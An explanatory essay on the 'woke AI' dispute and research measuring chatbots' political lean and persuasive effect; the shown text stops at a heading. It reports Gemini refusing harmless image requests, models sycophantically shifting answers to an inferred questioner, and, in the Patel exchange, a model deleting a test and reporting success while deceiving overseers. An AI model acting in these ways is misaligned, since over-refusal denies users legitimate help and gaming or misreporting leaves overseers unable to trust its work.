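# Is political bias in chatbots a serious AI safety problem?

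## The claim that "woke AI" is a central danger

Political bias in a chatbot is a tendency to favour one political side in what it asserts, argues, omits or refuses. Since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, several prominent figures in American technology have argued that this bias is among the gravest dangers of artificial intelligence. They call the problem "woke AI", meaning AI that puts progressive ideology above accuracy. The best known of them are Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI; David Sacks, an investor who became the White House's AI and crypto "czar" in 2025; and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Many AI safety researchers rank political bias far below loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them.

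### Where a chatbot's views come from

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers first train to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. The model picks up facts from that text, along with whatever opinions are common in it. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Typically, people grade the model's answers, and the training makes the kind of answer they liked more probable. Finally, the company writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the chatbot receives before the user writes anything.

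Slant can enter at any of these points without anyone intending it. The training text reflects whoever writes online, the grades reflect the graders and their guidelines, and company staff can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. Musk gave much the same explanation on Joe Rogan's podcast in October 2025. According to Speak AI's machine transcript, *#2404*, he blamed partly internet text and partly the human tutors who reward some answers and punish others.

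### What "safety" and "bias" mean in this dispute

Researchers who worry about loss of control use "AI safety" to mean the work of preventing it. AI companies also use the term for preventing harm to users and groups of people, for instance by stopping a chatbot from encouraging suicide or producing racist abuse. Critics of "woke AI" see much of this work as censorship presented as safety.

"Bias" is similarly ambiguous. Musk and Sacks use it to mean political slant, while civil rights groups usually mean discrimination. A hiring program that marks down women's applications is biased in the second sense even if it has no political slant. A company that adjusts a model to treat groups more equally may produce what looks to a conservative user like political slant, which is how the most famous case in the dispute began.

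### From ChatGPT to Gemini

Complaints about ChatGPT's politics started within months of its release. In a 2023 test that Daily Dot later recalled, someone asked whether the chatbot would use a racial slur to prevent a nuclear war, and it answered that using a slur was never permissible. In April 2023, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he feared OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. He promised a rival, "TruthGPT", and argued that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it, as Fortune (2023) reported. Musk had incorporated xAI in March, and he announced it in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November.

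At the start of February 2024, Google gave its chatbot, Gemini, the ability to create pictures of people. Users soon posted results that included, according to Gizmodo (2024), Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Musk was among the critics who called the company "woke". On 22 February, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that Google had stopped the feature.

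Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who then oversaw Google Search, gave Google's explanation the next day. The company had paused only the generation of images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that the feature was built on an image model called Imagen 2, and that Google had tuned it to avoid known failures of such tools, including violent or sexually explicit pictures. Google had also wanted the pictures to show a variety of people. He argued that someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want people of only one ethnicity.

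He named two faults:

- The tuning that made Gemini show a range of people failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as people in a particular historical setting.
- Over time the model became far more cautious than Google intended. It treated harmless requests as sensitive and refused them outright.

The first fault explains the Vikings, and the second explains the refusals. Raghavan denied that Google had meant Gemini to refuse pictures of any group, and wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get that picture. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but would not promise that it would stop producing embarrassing results.

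Sacks has since insisted that the pictures were "not an accident". By Raghavan's account, he is half right, because Google deliberately tuned the feature to show varied groups of people but did not set out to falsify history. Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked or who had approved it. Musk told Rogan that he had phoned Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said his team had built the model and another team at Google had altered it.

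The quarrel reached government policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing.

### Musk: bad values and forced lies

Musk has two arguments, which he tends to run together. He gave the first on Rogan's podcast, and Smart (2025), in *Elon Musk Claims 'Straight, White Men' Could Be Executed By AI*, quotes it at length. Set out as premises, it goes like this:

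1. Developers instil values in a model, and they may put the wrong one on top, for example that nothing is worse than misgendering (referring to someone as a gender they do not identify with).
2. AI will eventually become so powerful that nobody controls it, any more than chimpanzees control humans.
3. An AI that powerful will pursue its top value literally, at any cost to everything else.
4. Eliminating all humans would guarantee that nobody misgenders anyone.
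5. So an ideological value in a powerful enough model could end in human extinction.

Musk's argument is a version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that is familiar to safety researchers. In Bostrom's version, a machine with the goal of making paper clips turns the whole world into paper clips. In Musk's, the goal is a political value. His argument is therefore about loss of control. He assumes that people will lose control of superintelligent AI, and concludes that its values are the one thing they can still influence.

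Musk's evidence for the first premise is that ChatGPT and Gemini "at one point" rated misgendering Caitlyn Jenner, the former Olympic athlete and a transgender woman, as worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone. The question that circulated in February 2024 was slightly different. According to DT Next, users asked Gemini whether one should misgender Jenner if that would stop a nuclear apocalypse, and Gemini said no. That answer is foolish, but it is a rule about what a person may do, not a ranking of outcomes. Someone who believes lying is always wrong, even to save a life, need not think it would be good to kill every liar. Musk's fourth premise requires a model that tries to minimise the amount of misgendering in the world, and Gemini's answer is not evidence of one. In the same month, Daily Dot collected replies from Musk's own Grok that also opposed misgendering, although some users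 got a more nuanced response.

The second argument concerns lying. Musk made it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, using the example of HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. On Musk's reading, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and to keep them from learning about it, and it could follow both orders by delivering them dead.

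1. Making an AI politically correct means making it say things it does not believe, or giving it axioms that contradict each other.
2. An AI in that position will look for some way to satisfy all its instructions at once.
3. If the AI is powerful, the way it finds may be monstrous. Musk's phrase is that you can "make it go insane and do terrible things".
4. So developers should never make an AI lie, and political correctness is a case of doing so.

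The first premise combines two different faults, conflicting orders and false statements. HAL's problem was conflicting orders, which a model can have without saying anything false. A model can also repeat a falsehood from its training text without any internal conflict. The HAL story is therefore relevant only to training that makes a model's statements conflict with its other knowledge or goals.

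Patel accepted the moral of the film but questioned its scope. He told Musk that most of the computing power in training goes into teaching models to solve problems, and that little of this involves politics. A model in that kind of training can earn its reward by cheating, for example by deleting the test that its code was supposed to pass and then reporting success. Patel called this problem "more general than politics". Musk answered that reality is the best check, since a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel replied that an AI could be right about the physics and still deceive the people overseeing it.

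He had a similar doubt about Musk's remedy, an AI that seeks the truth above all, because Soviet and Nazi physicists also sought the truth about physics, and that did not make their governments safe to live under. Musk conceded that he was talking about probabilities. He hopes that an AI curious about the universe would keep humans around because they are more interesting than rocks.

### Andreessen: safety work turns into speech control

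Andreessen (2023) takes the opposite view of the technology. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published that June, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" and wrote that AI is mathematics and code, with no goals of its own. He instead fears the people who want to restrict its output.

1. Any platform that produces speech will have some restrictions. Andreessen accepts this, and gives child pornography and incitement to violence as examples.
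2. Once a framework for restricting speech exists, government agencies and activist groups will press to widen it, and the pressure does not let up.
3. The demands that drove social media moderation, over "hate speech" and "misinformation", have moved across to AI under the name "AI alignment".
4. AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", so control over what it may say will matter far more than control over posts.
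5. So safety work on AI output leads towards an authoritarian regime of speech.

Andreessen wrote that people who feared AI would kill everyone used the term "AI safety", while those worried about social harms used "AI alignment". Researchers who study loss of control also use "alignment" constantly, but they mean closing the gap between what a model tends to do and what its developers or users intend. They call that gap misalignment, and it can exist in a model with no political content.

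The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Andreessen insisted that this slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability", citing a decade of social media. Fortune (2023), reporting on the essay, noted that he gave no specific example of such censorship in AI. The critic Alan Jacobs, annotating the essay, doubted that the people who fear AI catastrophe are the same people who want speech codes. He added that the possibility of abusing a rule is no argument against having it, or there could be no laws at all. Events on social media also count against the claim of inevitability, since Musk loosened Twitter's rules after he bought it in 2022 and Meta dropped its American fact-checking programme in January 2025.

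Andreessen has grown more emphatic. In an interview that UnHerd (2024) reported in December, he said political control of AI was a thousand times, "maybe a million times", more dangerous than political control of social media. As an example, he claimed that the AI companies were "born woke" and that most of their staff agree with the censorship.

### Sacks: "1984", not "The Terminator"

Sacks made his case in November 2025 on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast, with Andreessen among the hosts. According to the transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), he preferred the phrase "Orwellian AI" to "woke AI", which he thought trivialised the matter.

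1. AI is becoming the main way in which people get information online.
2. Whoever sets a model's answers can distort them, and can rewrite history "in real time" to suit a current political agenda.
3. People in power will want to do this, and they already have the censorship apparatus that grew up around social media.
4. An AI assistant will also know a great deal about its user, which makes it a tool for surveillance as well.
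5. So the biggest risk of AI is the world of George Orwell's *1984*, and not the killer machines of James Cameron's *The Terminator*.

The argument would apply just as well if the slant came from a conservative government or an owner with strong opinions, and it does not assume that AI will have goals. Sacks told his hosts that he saw no evidence of AI forming its own objectives. He and Andreessen thus reject the premise of Musk's first argument, that a model will pursue values of its own beyond anyone's control. An experiment showing that political training makes a model behave dangerously would support Musk's argument but do little to support theirs.

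Sacks also argued that state laws against "algorithmic discrimination" would make AI models politically biased. He complained that Colorado, Illinois and California had all adopted some version of a rule under which a developer may be liable if a model's output has a disparate impact on a protected group, even when the output is accurate. The only way he could see to comply was to build in a "DEI layer" (for diversity, equity and inclusion) that withholds or sanitises answers. But this overstates the scope of the Colorado law. As passed in 2024, it covered systems that weigh heavily in decisions about such things as jobs, loans and housing, so a chatbot's unkind remark about immigrants would not normally come under it.

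Sacks also gave a reason in the interview to be less alarmed. He described the AI market as extremely competitive, with five big companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and called that a protection against central control. His scenario becomes much more likely if the market shrinks to one or two firms, which he said he did worry about, or if a government can pressure all the companies at once.

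### The quarrel with Anthropic

These two views of what is dangerous about AI clashed in October 2025. Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at the AI company Anthropic, had given a speech comparing people's fear of AI to a child's fear of shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when the light goes on, the creatures are real. Sacks responded on X by accusing Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

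On the podcast a few weeks later, Sacks called the analogy "self-indicting" because he took it as an admission that the fear was made up. But in his own retelling, the monsters are there when the light comes on, which means the fear was justified. His more substantial charge concerned California's SB 53, a law requiring large AI developers to be open about their safety practices. According to Sacks, a lawyer who had been in the audience reported that Clark conceded in the question session that the law was a stepping stone to a system in which the federal government approves new models before release. Sacks argued that such approvals would take months or years, favour companies with big lobbying teams and let China win the AI race. One of the hosts wondered why a company that believed AI was so dangerous was buying AI chips so fast.

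Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a public statement on 21 October. He denied that the company wanted to harm start-ups, which he described as important customers, and pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller firms. He also stressed how much Anthropic had in common with the administration, including its work for the Defense Department. He answered the suggestion that Anthropic's models were unusually biased by citing the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found the company's main model less politically biased than most of its rivals' models.

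## Whether chatbots lean left, and how anyone can tell

The Manhattan Institute's ranking, which Amodei cited, is one of many attempts to measure political bias in chatbots. Most find that the leading models lean left. Their results differ on how far the models lean and which lean most, partly because the testers have different ideas of what a neutral chatbot would do.

### Three standards of neutrality

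One standard for neutrality is closeness to the average voter. A tester asks a model and a sample of the public the same policy questions, and calls the model neutral if its answers are close to the public's.

Another is equal treatment. The tester writes mirrored prompts, which are identical except that they ask for opposite political sides, such as an essay for gun control and an essay against it. A model is even-handed if it answers both with equal quality, depth and willingness.

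A tester can also check whether the answers are accurate. The accurate answer is not always midway between the parties' positions, because on some questions one party's supporters are wrong.

The same model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Imagine one that takes all three (every number here is invented):

- On ten policy questions, the public splits 50–50 on average. The model picks the left-wing option on eight, which puts it 30 percentage points to the left of the public.
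- On 100 mirrored pairs, the model writes equally good essays for both sides in 96.
- Crime fell by 10% last year. The average Democrat thinks it fell by 8%, and the average Republican thinks it rose by 12%. The model answers that it fell by 10%.

This model looks slanted on the average-voter test but fair on the mirrored prompts. Its correct answer about crime is further from the Republican view than the average Democrat's answer is. A company could move the model's answer to the political midpoint by training it to say, falsely, that crime rose by 2%.

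### Questionnaires

Early studies gave models the same political quizzes that people take. The best known is the Political Compass Test, a website where people agree or disagree with 62 statements and are scored on two axes, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. In 2023 Hartmann and colleagues used it to place ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quarter. Motoki and colleagues compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers with those it gave while impersonating a party's supporter. The ordinary answers correlated almost perfectly with the Democratic impersonation (0.957) and slightly negatively with the conservative one (−0.118), according to *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026).

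A Stanford team took the average-voter approach, which Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) introduced to a general audience. The team compared models' answers with the spread of opinion in Pew Research Center polls and found that leading models' answers were closer to those of educated liberals than to those of the public as a whole.

The Political Compass Test is a poor measure of whether chatbots lean left. Almost anyone might agree with some of its statements. Plenty of conservatives would agree with the first, that economic globalisation should primarily serve humanity and not transnational corporations. Few people ask a chatbot to tick boxes, either. Studies since 2025 have therefore moved towards free-form answers to questions that users might plausibly ask.

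### Ratings by people of both parties

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) let ordinary Americans decide what counts as slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models, then showed pairs of answers to 10,007 people without naming the models. The participants made 180,126 judgments.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. On 18 of the 30 questions, supporters of both parties saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the answers. People perceived about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. Models from Musk's xAI had the second-highest perceived slant, while Google's and DeepSeek's were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

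In one example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish the death penalty because human life is always valuable. The answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and people rated it as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers presented more than one side and used words such as "complex" and "balance". People then saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

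This method measures perception, and people might perceive an unwelcome fact as slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this explains their result, because most of their questions are about values, which facts cannot settle, and because people in both parties noticed the slant. That is a good answer for questions like the death penalty, but it would not hold for vaccine safety, which is a factual matter. Hall told Harrison that an answer people see as neutral may be factually wrong.

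### The *Washington Post* test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put questions from the same study to newer models. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes the method. The newspaper limited each answer to 30 words, and a reporter marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The *Post* also asked every question five times to check that the models were consistent. An AI model sorted the repeated answers, and it agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the versions and percentages:

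| Model | Company | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | SpaceX | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and abolishing the electoral college, and gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "Christian values and conservative principles", offered a left-leaning argument 12 times more often than a right-leaning one.

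Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which usually has more room for context. The thirty-word limit is tight, but Gemini fitted two sides into it almost every time, so the limit cannot explain the whole difference between the models.

A more serious difficulty is that the scoring treats a balanced answer as the neutral one on every question. One question was whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the economy, and it is far from obvious that its answer was the best. The Decoder objected that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. That may explain some of the 80%, but not the results on taxes, the electoral college or the death penalty, on which Americans disagree mainly about values.

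### Does the questioner's identity produce the lean?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what it infers the user wants to hear. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) suspected that political questionnaires were partly measuring this. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, they tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the Political Compass Test, a political typology quiz from Pew and 1,540 questions from Pew's polls. When the prompt gave no hint of who was asking, all six models leaned left on all three.

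The researchers then repeated the 500 most partisan poll questions with a single sentence added, in which the questioner identified as either a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat. They counted how often each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans:

| Who is asking | Questions on which answers were closer to Democrats' (range across the six models) |
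|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |

One sentence was thus enough to move every model across the middle. The progressive introduction had much less effect, and a follow-up experiment suggests this is because the models already expected the questioner to want left-leaning answers. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time with no introduction and 87% after the progressive one. Asked to describe the unnamed questioner, they nearly always guessed a researcher, pollster or academic.

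So a questionnaire score is not a fixed property of a model. But a conservative who does not mention their politics will still get the default, left-leaning answer. Part of the imbalance arises because a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel also acknowledge that a model's account of what the questioner wants may not reveal what drives its answers.

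The *Post*'s questions and those of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall are probably less prone to this effect because they were open-ended, and models often cited the multiple-choice format as the clue that a researcher was asking. But this is a guess, because Törnberg and Schimmel experimented only with questionnaires.

### Refusals, and bias in a polite tone

Many bias tests discard refusals, in which a chatbot declines to answer or carry out a request, before scoring. This can hide differences in how often a model refuses prompts about different groups. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One model, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans but 20 of 60 about Americans.

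Putting the refusals back did not help, because most of the scoring tools that could tell answers apart rated a polite refusal as unbiased. The group that the model refused more often therefore looked better treated. Kashif and colleagues were studying nationality, but the same thing could happen with political parties. If a chatbot declines to write jokes mocking one party's leader but writes them about the other's, a test that scores only the finished jokes would not detect the difference. Reporting refusal rates separately for each side would reveal it.

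A polite answer can also be slanted. Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, looked at whether models explain one group's conduct by its circumstances but blame another group personally. Han had an AI judge score the same model's explanations under different sets of instructions. Under one set, the differences were largest where the prompts named the groups, but under two others they were smallest there. The instructions help determine the result, so anyone who uses an AI judge needs to publish them.

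"Left" and "right" also describe some disputes poorly. Alali and colleagues tested nine models on 24 issues, most of them outside American politics. The models nearly always took a side, but they tended to favour the country whose language the prompt used, and switching languages was the most effective way to change their position. DeepSeek's model consistently supported the Chinese government. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) used 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries instead of quiz questions. Most models supported posts from Ukrainian politicians and opposed those from Russia's ruling party, a pattern that an American left–right scale would not capture.

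### What causes the lean

Nobody outside the companies can settle why chatbots lean left, because the companies disclose little about their training. The usual explanation starts with the text the models are trained on. Meta blamed "the types of training data available on the internet", according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke*. Fine-tuning seems to push models further left, perhaps because graders, by preference or under company guidelines, reward answers that sound considerate towards vulnerable groups.

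Grok and Arya both leaned left in the *Post*'s test, even though their companies set out to build less progressive chatbots. This is evidence against the idea that progressive staff are the whole cause. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their output. The other companies are still responsible for their chatbots' lean, because Gemini's results and the neutrality instruction that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tried show that a developer who wants more balanced answers can get them.

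### What the companies measure

OpenAI holds that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October, the company divides bias into five kinds:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
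- refusing political questions without good reason

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each in five versions ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Its own model, GPT-5 thinking, then graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

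OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If one response in 100 were political (an invented figure), 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions.

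In November 2025, Anthropic tested its own models and four rival models with 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics for *Measuring political bias in Claude*. The requests ranged from persuasive essays to funny stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
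| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic regards the top four models as roughly equal. It also counted refusals, which ranged from almost none for Grok to 9% for Llama 4. The test detects when a model refuses one side but answers the other, because the two responses are then unequal, but the even-handedness score does not show which side got the worse answer.

Having Claude grade Claude is an obvious weakness. Anthropic checked the grading by giving a sample to GPT-5, which agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. High agreement doesn't prove the grades are fair, because models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models labelling news articles often took neutral ones for left-leaning. Anthropic's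 *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them only said the issue was complex, while Claude did not.

Anthropic has since repeated the test on newer models. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. At the time, the company was also working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression.

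Meta went furthest in conceding the critics' point. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). It wanted a model that could explain both sides of a contentious issue, and said that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3.

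Critics told Axios that this was a political gesture to the Trump administration. The gay rights organisation GLAAD complained that Llama 4 had begun to mention conversion therapy. The major medical bodies condemn this practice, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation. If GLAAD is right, Meta made Llama 4 more balanced but less accurate.

### Why company results and outside tests disagree

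OpenAI and Google both said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers that the *Post* reported. The companies and the *Post* may both be telling the truth, because a model's answers can depend on its system prompt. The *Post* tested the models through the interface for software developers, using its own short system prompt, while people using the ChatGPT or Claude app get the company's prompt. Anthropic says that system prompts can noticeably change how even-handed a model is. In Anthropic's own comparison, Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

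The choice of requests also matters. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts, while Anthropic found that it refused 9% of a different set. A bigger difference is that the *Post* asked what the United States should do, while most of Anthropic's prompts asked for help with a task. A model can write excellent essays for and against the death penalty and still answer, when asked directly, that the country should abolish it. That would explain how Claude models can score about 95% on Anthropic's test while another Claude model gives only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers to the *Post*.

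OpenAI can less easily defend itself by saying that it uses a different standard. Its definition counts one-sided coverage of contested questions as bias, and GPT-5.5's answer to the *Post* was that the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on corporate election spending should be overturned. OpenAI's models also did badly by other measures. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants saw the most slant in OpenAI's models and the least in Google's, and the *Post* ranked the two companies the same way a year later. Gemini also ranked first and GPT-5 second from last on Anthropic's mirrored prompts, even though those test a different behaviour.

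## Whether slanted answers sway people, and who controls the slant

For Sacks's argument to hold, chatbots must have a measurable lean, their slanted answers must change what people think, and someone must be in a position to choose the slant. Most experiments on whether chatbots change people's views used chatbots that researchers had told to persuade, so they show what a campaign or a government could do with a chatbot on purpose. Fewer studies have looked at the ordinary answers people get when nobody is trying to persuade them, and those are the studies that bear directly on the default lean of ChatGPT and its rivals.

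### Chatbots told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiment, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 UK adults and used 19 models to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the original effect remained.

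The supposed facts were not always true. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when it had to use facts to persuade, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

A companion study in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before real elections. Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Few of these Americans changed how they planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, the shifts reached 10 points and about one person in ten switched their vote intention, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that roughly a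 third of the effect lasted a month.

These effects can be large by the standards of politics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a campaign-style video in the same experiment. The video raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

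In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their own names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, but most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Instructing models to argue with information was among the best ways to change minds but the worst way to get signatures.

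Participants in all these studies were paid to talk with a chatbot. Those in the *Nature* study also knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). During a real campaign, people can close the chat window, and they also hear from the other side.

### Slant without a sales pitch

A hidden slant is closer to what Sacks fears. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Americans a version of GPT-3.5 with secret instructions to answer as a liberal, as a conservative or neutrally. In one task the participants played a mayor dividing money between four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it. People who met a model from the other side moved towards it:

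| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The last Republican figure could be due to chance, but the rest of the pattern is clear. Participants who recognised the bias were no less affected by it. In a second task, about obscure policies, even the supposedly neutral model moved members of both parties to the left on the liberal-backed topics.

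A model can sway people without conversing with them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports a study of 2,582 participants by researchers at Cornell and elsewhere. The researchers gave people an autocomplete tool with a built-in opinion while they wrote about issues such as the death penalty. These people moved almost half a point towards the tool's position on a five-point scale, and so did those who accepted none of its suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. About three-quarters of those who got suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

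In both experiments, though, the researchers chose the slant and made it strong. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test of a default slant. In it, 1,912 Americans read about two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read ones that GPT-4o wrote without political instructions. All the versions were factually accurate. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and their answers were scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

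Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and GPT-4o's averaged 3.57. This 0.1-point difference is statistically significant but small, about half of what a deliberately liberal summary produced. It was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Shu and colleagues measured opinions right after the reading, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted a day. They also used Wikipedia as the baseline, and it may have a slant of its own.

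Conversations about candidates may sway people more. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with three models over five exchanges. The models consistently expressed pro-Biden views, whatever the participant's politics, and participants leaned more towards Biden afterwards. These were 2024 models, and few people discuss presidential candidates with a chatbot for five exchanges.

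Evidence from outside the laboratory is even scarcer. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) tracked political discussion on Reddit before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that neutral users moved towards liberal positions while discussion became more civil. But people may have used ChatGPT to write some of those comments, in which case its slant would appear in the text without anyone having changed their mind.

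Slanted answers do sway people, but the default slant that researchers have measured so far moves them much less than readers would expect from the headline numbers for persuasion. A small effect could still matter if it reaches enough people. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete study, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. That many votes could be enough, but the effect would have to last until polling day and change how people vote, and no study of default slant has shown either.

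### Whether a warning helps

Warnings reduced the influence of slanted AI text in one study but not in another. In the autocomplete study, a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's line about making mistakes left the effect intact. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, instead told people that someone can prompt a chatbot to persuade and that it may present one side selectively. In a sample of 3,208 Americans, this message cut the change in attitudes by about half. Also telling people which way the model would argue made no significant further difference. The disclaimer may have failed because a warning about errors does not alert people to persuasion, although the two studies differed in other ways too.

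Warnings about bias also make a chatbot less persuasive when it is right. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, among 2,144 Americans. Some first read that the model was biased against their own party, which reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 34% reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the strongest warning. Warned participants stayed engaged and argued more. A politician who calls chatbots "woke" may therefore protect some supporters from slanted answers but keep others from learning that they are wrong.

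### Companies choose the default

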